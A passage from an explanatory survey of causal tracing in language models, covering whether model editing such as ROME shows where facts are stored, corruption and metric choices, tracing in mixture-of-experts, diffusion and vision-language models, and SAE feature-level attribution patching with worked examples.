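|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when the subject is noised | 3.2 |

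The result for Fact Erasure is especially surprising, since knowing where a fact is stored ought to help most with removing it.

Fact Forcing is the editing task most like tracing because it uses the same noised input and the same target. It restored some relation between the tracing effect and edit success, mainly for fine-tuning, where the tracing effect alone explained about 10% of the variance. For ROME, tracing added only 0.3 points. Fact Amplification, which has the same target but a clean subject, showed a weaker relation, so Hase and colleagues attribute the stronger one to the noise. A layer that helps the model recover from a noised subject may well be a good place to train that recovery. But Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even for this task they found it better to ignore the traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

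### Why edits work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." One MLP with a rewritten matrix may add enough of "Paris" to the residual stream to outweigh what five or ten other layers contribute towards "Seattle".

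Editing a model at one location can change the fact it outputs, even if the original fact was stored elsewhere. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored at that location.

The explanation fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. But if the conjecture is right, a successful edit at one layer can't show that the original fact was stored there. It is also unclear how interchangeable layers are. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Zhao and colleagues for the claim that swapping layers changes little, while Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

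Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way an edit could work in the wrong place. They patched activations along a single direction, copying only that component of a vector from another run. In GPT-2 Small, a layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space have no effect on the output. A direction can include one part that differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, and another that could affect the output but normally barely varies. Patching along this direction uses the difference in the first part to switch on the second, which opens a path the model doesn't normally use.

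They demonstrated this on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Patching one direction in the layer-8 MLP cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Removing the part of that direction with no effect on the output reduced the drop to 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which can't have stored anything about the task.

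"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports the same illusion when patching makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". It also shows that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to patching along a single direction over a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL. A ROME edit might therefore succeed by activating an unused path through an MLP that had no part in recalling the original fact.

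### Is a successful edit evidence for a location?

An edit that works at the chosen location is informative about where a fact is stored only if it would have failed elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, checked this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 heads and made the model more truthful by shifting their outputs along the average difference between truthful and untruthful answers.

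Wang and Veitch initially found that the same kind of shift worked far better at the selected heads than at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But they computed the shift from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe would also tend to get a poor shift. To compare the heads more fairly, they used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads.

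With these optimised edits, the selected heads did about as well as training across all the heads, but in many cases random heads did too. Of 24 random heads tried one at a time, five each matched the full training, and none of those five had a high probe score.

The result is relevant to ROME because ROME also optimises its edit. It searches for the vector v\* that best produces "Paris" from the chosen MLP, so a high score partly reflects how good the search is. ROME's rewrite score of more than 96% at almost every layer of GPT-J is what we would expect if edits work at many locations. The comparison isn't exact, since truthfulness may be more diffuse than a single fact and Wang and Veitch edited attention heads instead of MLPs, but their argument about evidence still applies.

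Wang and Veitch also point out that "localized" can mean different things. In the weak sense, it means only that an edit at some location can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows. In the strong sense, it means that the location is necessary or unique, which would have to be true for someone to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads. There may be useful meanings in between, but they see none that fits a location where editing works no better than at a random one.

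### Choosing a layer for the whole model

Tracing may still help to choose one layer for all edits to a model, which is how Meng and colleagues used it. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of three models, mainly with a revised version of ROME. The best single layer for a whole dataset was usually almost as good as the best layer for each fact. The gaps were largest on a dataset of biographies, where edits to GPT-2 XL had an accuracy of 0.890 with the best layer for each fact, 0.826 with the best single layer and 0.689 with the layer chosen by tracing.

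Choosing a layer by tracing beat choosing one at random. A gradient-based method had an overall score about 2% higher than tracing on average in GPT-2 XL, and it was much faster. This fits Hase and colleagues' finding that the choice of layer matters a lot, while the trace of the particular fact hardly matters.

The value of tracing also depends on the model. Park and Jo compared tracing scores and editing success across the layers of two diffusion models, and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. Edits to Dream kept working in later layers, where the tracing scores had fallen. The high correlation in LLaDA is again across layers, so it doesn't show that tracing can pick the right layer for a given fact.

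*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 3, 95.2% of edits succeeded at layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% at the last three layers and 96.0% at layers chosen separately for each input. These differences are small, so an edit's success is weak evidence that it was made at the right layer. Researchers still choose layers by tracing, as in *Moir* (2026), although *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found that rewording the prompt can change the traced layer.

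### Removing a fact for good

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply to Hase and colleagues that permanently removing "Seattle" may require finding where the model stores it, even if making the model say "Paris" may not. They argue that tracing favours the parts of a model that extract an answer and prepare it for output. Editing those parts hides the fact from one kind of prompt, but the parts that look it up keep supplying it.

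They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with facts about which sport an athlete plays. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict the sport and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned each model to give a wrong sport, updating either these MLPs or the same number of parameters in components chosen by tracing.

To try to bring the old facts back, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This restored up to 63% of the original accuracy when tracing had chosen where to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits targeted the lookup MLPs. Probes could still read the true sport almost perfectly from early layers after the edits guided by tracing.

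This is good evidence that location can affect how durable an edit is, and it counts against using tracing to find that location. But the test was narrow. The retraining comparison was informative for only one task, because the old facts came back too easily in another and hardly at all in the rest. The best locations for that task also came from probes, an observational method that then did well when the researchers intervened.

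Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, planted facts in known locations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10% of the vectors that the MLPs use to write to the residual stream. They then tried to make the models forget target facts by changing either those same vectors or an equal number of others. Across four unlearning methods, changing the vectors where the facts had been planted gave no significant advantage in the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the rest (every p-value was above 0.3).

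Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion about localisation. They planted invented personal details in random sets of individual weights in two OLMo models and checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights. A score of 0.5 means a method doesn't distinguish those weights from others, and 1 means it distinguishes them perfectly. On email addresses in the smaller model, no existing method scored above 0.515. These methods included AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that edits layers suggested by earlier tracing work. A method given the right weights scored 0.915, and the model it was applied to leaked the fewest addresses after further training meant to restore them.

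Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the method that was given the right weights also used a different training objective from the others. For phone numbers and driver's licences, one of the imprecise methods resisted the attack as well as the precise one did. Because they scattered the details at random over individual weights, no method that selects whole layers could have located them precisely.

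Lee and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they changed only the location, but they didn't test whether retraining would bring the forgotten facts back. The two results are therefore compatible, since many locations may work for changing what a model says and fewer for removing what it has learned.

### Carrying an answer and storing it

Hase and colleagues think tracing still shows where a model's representations carry factual information, while editing shows where to intervene to change the model's output. For example, a state can carry "Seattle" forward from an earlier layer, and an edit can replace "Seattle" at a layer that didn't supply it.

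The finding about the last subject token still holds, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. The severing test is also still evidence for the role of MLPs in a range of layers. But neither result identifies the weights that hold a particular fact, and ROME's success doesn't either.

Evidence about weights requires a test that changes the weights while holding the input fixed. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, developed one for instruction following. They took a base model and a version with further training in following instructions, copied the weights of one component from the trained model into the base model, and ran both on the same input. Their score is the share of the difference between the two models, in an internal state linked to following the instruction, that the copied weights make up:

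effect = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

Here F measures how strongly that internal state is present. Among the possible sources, the components whose weights mattered most were in early layers, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on. Those heads could look important in a test of activations even if further training had stored the ability mainly in other weights.

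The method needs two models that differ in the ability under study. For the Space Needle, we would need one copy of a model that had learned the building's location and another that hadn't. We could then copy weights from the first into the second and see which ones make it answer "Seattle". Causal tracing can rank the activations that carry the answer forward, but it can't show which weights store the fact.

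## How much does the result depend on the settings, the wording and the model?

Ranking activations with causal tracing requires choosing how to damage the prompt, how much to restore at once and how to score the recovery. If other reasonable choices gave a different ranking, the result would reflect the method as much as the model. Most of the evidence for the early site comes from one set of choices, and much of it from GPT models.

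### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding Gaussian noise and swapping the subject for a similar one. For example, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", for which the right answer is Kyoto. They then restored activations from the Eiffel Tower run and measured how far "Paris" recovered. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. They built 145 such pairs from Meng and colleagues' data and used each pair in both directions.

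In GPT-2 XL, restoring the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at the last subject token had an effect that peaked clearly near layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was hardly visible when the subject was swapped instead. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model "off distribution". A model never sees randomly altered token vectors during training, so parts of it may malfunction on them, and restoring one clean state may not repair the other parts.

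Zhang and Nanda's evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found "name mover" heads, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads switched to "John". Adding noise to the second "John" instead split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21).

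The split alone isn't strong evidence of a malfunction, because a model that can't read the repeated name lacks the information to rule out either name. Zhang and Nanda found stronger evidence by restoring the heads that steer the name movers. This brought back the model's full preference for the right name after swapping (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise also gave a negative score to an early head that normally helps with the task. They call this evidence tentative, and it concerns names in a small model, not facts in GPT-2 XL.

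Noise doesn't exaggerate every peak. In GPT-J, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. The paper reporting these results doesn't call the results from noise illusory or inflated.

The gap on facts may arise partly because the two methods remove different information. Noise hides the fact that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark, while swapping in Kinkakuji Temple preserves it, since the temple is a landmark too. A trace with noise can therefore attribute an effect to states that carry general information about the subject, while a trace with swapping measures only the effect of information that separates Paris from Kyoto. The swapped prompt also makes the unrestored layers favor "Kyoto", and the restored layers have to outweigh that effect.

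Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever possible. Noise remains useful for prompts with no similar subject of the same length.

The choice of tokens to corrupt also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", every combination of method and score missed at least two of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every combination found all three.

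### Probability or logit difference?

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Zhang and Nanda recommend scoring a restoration by the logit difference between the right answer and a particular wrong one:

LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Kyoto)

They then calculate the fraction restored, with LD in place of probability.

The logit difference equals the natural logarithm of P(Paris) / P(Kyoto), so it depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If a component halves the probability of "Paris" and doesn't change the probability of "Kyoto", the logit difference falls by about 0.69, whatever the starting probabilities. The probability of "Paris" falls by 25 percentage points if it started at 50%, but by only 1.5 points if it started at 3%.

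Probability is a poor metric for finding components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. GPT-2 Small has two such heads, called "negative name movers", in the task with names. Swapping left the right name with an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it with probability but found it with logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they could detect neither head with it, though logit difference still worked.

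Logit difference also cancels anything that raises both answers equally, such as a head that promotes names in general. But the result depends on which wrong answer is chosen. A component could get a high score by suppressing "Kyoto" without promoting "Paris".

The choice of score also affects how much the last subject token stands out. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers at that token and divided the total by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. The ratios below are for windows of five layers.

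| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the metric, the summed effect was larger at the middle tokens than at the last subject token. This weakens the case for the last subject token more than any of Meng and colleagues' own checks did. But the sums include the first few layers, where restoring MLPs has a large effect in GPT-2 on any task, so they don't measure the middle-layer site alone.

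### How a window sharpens a peak

Restoring several layers together may have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. To measure this, Zhang and Nanda restored the MLPs at the last subject token one at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. If the layers acted independently, these sums would match the effects of restoring the same layers together.

With Meng and colleagues' settings, which used noise to corrupt the input and probability as the metric, restoring a window of layers together gave a higher peak than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak was 1.40 times higher for a window of three layers, 1.75 times higher for five and 1.59 times higher for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

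Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. Restoring a window of layers may stop corrupted information from passing between them, which restoring one layer can't do. Or the layers may jointly compute something that no single layer computes. They advise researchers to restore single layers first and to use windows only if the single-layer effects are too small.

### Three ways to mention the Eiffel Tower

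If a trace shows where the model recalls a fact, rewording the prompt should make little difference. *KnowledgeDebugger*, which presents a graphical tool for tracing and editing facts, gives a small counterexample in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

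Three prompts about the Space Needle gave layers 18, 14 and 14. In total, the detailed evidence is six prompts about two facts. The tool's developers saw similar patterns for other facts but give no figures, and they say firm conclusions would need a deeper study. They also found that rewordings usually led to the same general region of the model.

Two of the Eiffel Tower prompts begin with the same three words. A GPT model's state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so its clean states at "Eiffel Tower" are identical in both prompts. The difference in peak layer, 16 versus 20, must therefore come from how the model uses those states when it processes the rest of the prompt, or from chance differences in the noise, which could easily move a broad peak by a few layers. In either case, the peak layer isn't a fixed property of the stored fact.

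A single word in the prompt can also affect recall. The developers converted the model's intermediate states into vocabulary scores for the three Space Needle prompts. In the two that ended with "downtown", but not in the third, "Seattle" was among the top ten tokens as early as layers 2 and 3, well before the traced layers. This suggests that the model was partly matching "downtown" with "Seattle" without using the subject.

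### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen or Llama models that had been trained further. For each model, the researchers used 100 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly.

In the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect, as expected. In most of the Qwen-based models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, and in several of them it was more prominent than the MLP effect. DeepSeek's models behaved like the models they were based on, so its version of Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear contribution from early attention.

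Choe and colleagues got a different result when they severed the attention or MLP layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

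Restoring attention helped the Qwen-based models a lot, but severing it hardly hurt them. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing doesn't suppress attention enough, because information can take another route when one attention layer is blocked.

Choe and colleagues tested where models store facts by setting module outputs to zero. On an intact prompt, they zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in five consecutive layers and collected the model's 50 most likely next tokens. They then measured what share of these tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share fell sharply when they zeroed early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, and when they zeroed early attention in most Qwen-based models. They took the Qwen result as confirmation that those models store many facts in early attention layers.

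The zeroing test is good evidence that Qwen models need early attention, but weaker evidence that they store facts there. Early attention may only be assembling the subject's name for the MLPs, as Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues concluded from the same combination of results in GPT-J. If so, zeroing attention would still lower the score, because the MLPs would receive an incomplete name. The score also counts any word related to the subject, so it doesn't test whether the model recalls the particular fact. Setting the output to zero may also give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive, a concern Zhang and Nanda raise about ablation in general.

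A result from Choe and colleagues counts against the assembly explanation. They repeated the restoration test with 100 single-token subjects, which need no assembly, and the Qwen models still showed stronger early attention effects than the GPT models. But attention may prepare the subject in some other way, since a token can attend to itself and to the words before it.

Some models don't fit the division between families. GPT-2 Large also showed a clear early attention effect. Llama 3.2 3B resembled the GPT models under restoration but depended on early attention under zeroing, and DeepSeek's 7B version of Qwen gave inconsistent results. Park and Jo traced the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and found its main early site in the MLPs, with attention secondary. The safest conclusion is that Qwen models have an additional early attention effect, but its size relative to the MLP effect depends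 on the model and the test.

Nobody has yet explained the difference. Choe and colleagues compared MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, and none of these predicted the pattern. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have MLPs of similar width and the same type of attention, but the researchers classed one as relying on early MLPs and the other on early attention.

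### Tracing a model with experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, in place of one large MLP. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Restoring that sum can show that the layer matters, but not whether the effect comes from one expert or several.

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) adapted tracing to separate the experts. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which chooses 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which chooses 2 of 8. They still added noise to the subject, but scored recovery by the logit difference between the true answer and CounterFact's false one.

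The main difficulty is that noise can change which experts the router picks. To measure an expert's contribution in a given run, Lu and colleagues removed its output but kept the router's other choices and weights as they were:

c_e = (layer's expert output) − (the same output without expert e)

δ_e = c_e(clean run) − c_e(corrupted run)

They added δ_e to the layer's output in the corrupted run and measured the recovery. An expert contributes zero to any run in which the router didn't pick it.

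For each model, Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested those choices on another 128. This avoids the bias of picking the highest of many noisy scores and then reporting that score.

| | Qwen3 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen | 44 | 19 |
| Gain from restoring the whole expert output | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the chosen expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
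| Chosen expert's gain minus that of other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the layer's gain. The effect was specific to the fact, because using the same expert's δ_e from a different fact gave −0.032. Most of the gain came from raising the true answer's score (0.394) and the rest from lowering the false one's (0.069). In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other active one. The two experts the router picked together beat random pairs by 0.303, so the effect came from the pair rather than from the chosen expert alone.

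These effects are modest. Noise lowered Qwen3's logit difference by about 5.7 on average, so restoring all of layer 44's expert output recovered less than a sixth of the loss. Restoring the single expert never made the true answer the model's top prediction. The gain from restoring that expert also depended on the amount of noise. It was 0.098 with noise of one standard deviation, 0.459 with three and 0.478 with four.

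Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, where the late site is, so their results don't show whether mixture-of-experts models have an early site at the subject. They also say that their method doesn't identify where knowledge is stored. They compared only two models, which differ in many ways, so the cause of the contrast between them is unclear.

### Tracing a model that fills in blanks

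Masked diffusion models required different changes. These models start from a row of mask tokens and replace them over several steps, so they have no "next token" whose probability a researcher could measure. Park and Jo added eight masks to the end of each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask. They ran the model only once, because filling in the masks step by step would mix the effects of different layers. They added no noise to the masks and used only one-token answers.

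The number of masks is a setting that GPT models don't have. A diffusion model attends in both directions, so masks after the prompt can change its states at the subject. Park and Jo chose eight masks to resemble the model's normal input during generation.

Early peaks were higher for the third of facts predicted most confidently than for the third predicted least confidently. But the diffusion models still had lower peaks when Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities. LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as Llama 3's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen2.5's. For facts with a clean probability above 0.9, restoration recovered 86% of the lost probability in Llama 3 and 49% in LLaDA.

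Park and Jo found a similar location with two other methods. They scored MLPs by multiplying activations by gradients, and by setting ten layers of MLP outputs to zero. Across layers, these scores had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the tracing scores in the two diffusion models.

They then traced three more pairs of models. The early MLP effect was strongest at the last subject token in five of these six models, but at the first subject token in DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model that started from GPT-2 Medium's weights. Edits to DiffuGPT-m still worked best at the last subject token. The early site was within the subject's name in every model, but its exact position can vary.

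### Recalling a fact from a picture

A vision-language model can answer questions about a landmark that appears only in a photograph, so there may be no subject tokens to corrupt. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, added noise to the vectors that represent the image. They compared the result with noise on the landmark's name in the text-only model that each vision-language model was built on. (For Gemma 3, which learned from images and text together from the start, they used the same model for both.)

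The researchers estimated the effects using attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation to activation patching, on 100 correctly answered questions per model. They scored changes to the model's whole next-token distribution, not just to the right answer. They chose the amount of noise separately for each model, after trying multipliers from 1 to 10.

With text, every model had an early site at the subject's name and a later one at the end of the prompt. Both sites involved attention as well as MLPs. With images, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B still had both sites, but three LLaVA-type models had only the later one. Models of this type connect an existing language model to an image encoder with relatively little further training.

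This difference matched a difference in accuracy. LLaVA-MORE correctly answered 23% of the questions from images, compared with 41% for its language model when given the names, even though the researchers counted only questions where the model had recognised the subject. Gemma 3 12B scored 40% with either images or names. Probes could identify the pictured object from the earliest layers in Gemma and Qwen, but only from the middle layers onwards in the LLaVA models. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that the LLaVA models recognise the object too late to use the early MLPs.

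They tested this by copying early MLP outputs from the language models into the LLaVA models, using questions that only the language models had answered correctly. This corrected an average of 35% of the wrong answers, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. The improvement suggests that the early MLPs play a role, but most of the errors remained. The result is useful evidence for the early site because the researchers used the trace to predict what would repair the models and then tested that prediction.

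### What a tracing paper needs to report

These studies agree on a broad pattern but not on its strength, and their numbers are rarely on the same scale. Before comparing two traces, a reader needs to know:

- How the researchers corrupted the prompt, and at which tokens. For noise, this includes the number of random draws and how they measured σ. Meng and colleagues measured it over a sample of text, Choe and colleagues over the subjects' tokens, and Lu and colleagues over the model's whole embedding matrix, so "3σ" can mean different amounts of noise. For swapping, it includes the replacement subjects.
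- What they restored, at which token and over how many layers. They should also say whether they number layers from 0 or 1, since layer 17 in one paper may be layer 18 in another.
- How they scored recovery. A logit difference needs a named wrong answer, and a fraction restored needs the clean and corrupted values behind it.
- Which facts they used, in what exact wording, and how they selected them. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on Zhang and Nanda's prompts but 27.0% on Meng and colleagues' 1,000 facts, so even the same model may start with different amounts to lose.
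- Which version of the model they ran and at which position they measured its answer. For a mixture-of-experts model they also need to say whether they kept the routing fixed, and for a diffusion model how many masks they added.
- Whether they ran the restorations or estimated them from gradients, and whether they chose the reported layer on the same facts they used to measure its effect.

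## How can the same test be applied to single features?

We can't tell from causal tracing which of the things encoded in a restored vector mattered. Lu and colleagues narrowed the test to single experts. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), we can run a finer test by damaging the subject's name, returning one feature to its clean activation, and measuring how far the right answer recovers.

### Restoring one feature

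Suppose we have an SAE for the residual stream after layer 15. To score feature i at one token position:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, record the state x_clean at that position, and encode it to get the feature activations z_clean.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the state x_corr, its feature activations z_corr and the output measure m_corr (for example, the logit difference between "Seattle" and a wrong city).
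3. Decode z_corr to get the reconstruction x̂_corr, and compute the reconstruction error e = x_corr − x̂_corr.
4. Copy z_corr and replace only entry i with its clean value. Call the result z′.
5. Decode z′ and add the error back: x′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + e.
6. Run the corrupted prompt again with x′ in place of x_corr, let the later layers compute as normal, and record the output measure m′.
7. The feature's indirect effect is m′ − m_corr.

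Without the error in step 5, the state would change even if we restored nothing, and the score would mix the feature's effect with the damage from a poor reconstruction. With it, everything but the one feature cancels out:

x′ = x_corr + (z_i,clean − z_i,corr) d_i

Here d_i is the feature's direction, column i of W_dec.

Restoring every feature and the error together gives x_clean exactly, which is ordinary causal tracing of that hidden state.

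Marks and colleagues define the effect in the opposite direction. They put a feature's corrupted value into the clean run, which tests whether the feature is necessary. The arithmetic is the same with the two runs swapped. When they have only one prompt, they set the feature to zero instead.

Adding noise to the subject may work less well for single features than in ordinary tracing. Researchers train SAEs on activations from normal text, so an SAE may encode a noised subject badly and leave more of the activation in the error term. Swapping the subject for a similar one probably avoids most of this problem, since both prompts are then normal text.

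### Counting the runs

If GPT-2 XL has an SAE with 16,000 features after each of its 48 layers, the number of runs needed to test every feature at every position of an eight-token prompt, with ten draws of noise as in Meng and colleagues' experiments, is 16,000 × 8 × 48 × 10 = 61,440,000.

We can skip most features, because restoring a feature that is inactive in both runs changes nothing. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained SAEs on versions of GPT-2 Small, and an average of 32 of the 12,288 SAE features were active at each token. If 32 were active here too, at most about 64 features per position would be active in either run. The table assumes 100 runs per second.

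| What gets its own run | Runs for one prompt | Time for one prompt | Time for 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hidden state | 3,840 | 38 seconds | 11 hours |
| Every active feature | 245,760 | 41 minutes | 28 days |
| Every feature | 61,440,000 | 7 days | 19 years |

The exact test is practical for one prompt, or for a short list of features, but not for a whole dataset. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for this kind of analysis, one run per active feature takes a lot of compute even for small models. Larger models and longer prompts require much more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

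### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on gradients. Hold everything else in the corrupted run fixed and treat the output measure m as a function of one number, the activation z of feature i at one position. The effect we want is m(z_clean) − m(z_corr). If m is close to a straight line between the two values, its slope at the corrupted value is enough to predict the change:

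m(z_clean) ≈ m(z_corr) + (z_clean − z_corr) × ∂m/∂z

Subtracting m(z_corr) from both sides gives the estimated effect at that position. To get one score for the feature, we add up the positions, which we index by t:

score_i = Σ_t (z_i,t,clean − z_i,t,corr) × ∂m/∂z_i,t

Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor expansion. It saves so much time because a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient of m with respect to the residual stream at every layer and position. The slope for any feature is then the dot product of that gradient with the feature's direction:

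∂m/∂z_i = d_i · ∂m/∂x

Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every feature at once. With ten draws of noise, the Space Needle prompt takes 11 forward passes and 10 backward passes instead of 61 million runs.

Elimadi replaces the state x with x + x̂ − x̂, treating the second x̂ as a constant when computing gradients. The value is still x, so reconstruction error doesn't change the model's output, but gradients can now flow through the features.

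Adding up a feature's effects across positions can hide them, since a feature that helps at "Needle" and hurts at "of" may total near zero. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate when all the prompts follow one template, and add the effects up only when positions in different prompts don't correspond. To avoid the same cancellation across prompts, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's estimate before averaging.

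### A worked example with three features

Suppose three features are active at the end of "Space Needle". Feature A responds to Seattle, B to Paris and C to towers. Suppose also that the logit difference depends on their activations a, b and c like this (the formula is invented for illustration):

m = 0.5a − 0.25b + 0.1c + 0.15c²

| Feature | Corrupted activation | Clean activation | Slope in the corrupted run | Estimated effect | Actual effect |
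|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The estimates for A and B are exact because m is linear in a and b. B works against "Seattle" but gets a positive score because the noise had raised its activation, and restoring B lowers that activation again.

Attribution patching ranks C last, but restoring C has the largest effect of the three. The slope is only 0.1 when C is off and rises to 1.3 as C reaches its clean value. Something similar could happen in a real model if a later neuron stays off until its input is large enough.

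### Repairing the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts. For a single feature, their formula is

actual effect − estimate = ½ × (z_clean − z_corr)² × curvature + remainder

where the curvature is the second derivative of m at the corrupted value. For C it is 0.3, so the first part is ½ × 16 × 0.3 = 2.4, which is all of the missing effect. Because this part grows with the square of the change in activation, a corruption that changes activations more tends to make the estimates less reliable.

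Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 or above means the error may be as large as the estimate, and the score for C is 2.4 / 0.4 = 6. They calculate the curvature term with one extra backward pass and add it to estimates with scores in that range. This would correct C completely, but only because the invented formula has no higher powers. For large changes, they split the path from one activation to the other into several steps and correct each one.

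They also found that most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from the nonlinearity at the component itself. The two sources of curvature differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their experiments don't show how large the problem is for SAE features, because they left the extra curvature from an SAE's encoder to future work.

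**Integrated gradients** deal with curvature by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean activations. Marks and colleagues use ten points. For C, these would be 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6, where the average slope is 0.64, so the estimate is 4 × 0.64 = 2.56. This is much closer to 2.8 than the earlier estimate of 0.4, and more points would bring it closer still.

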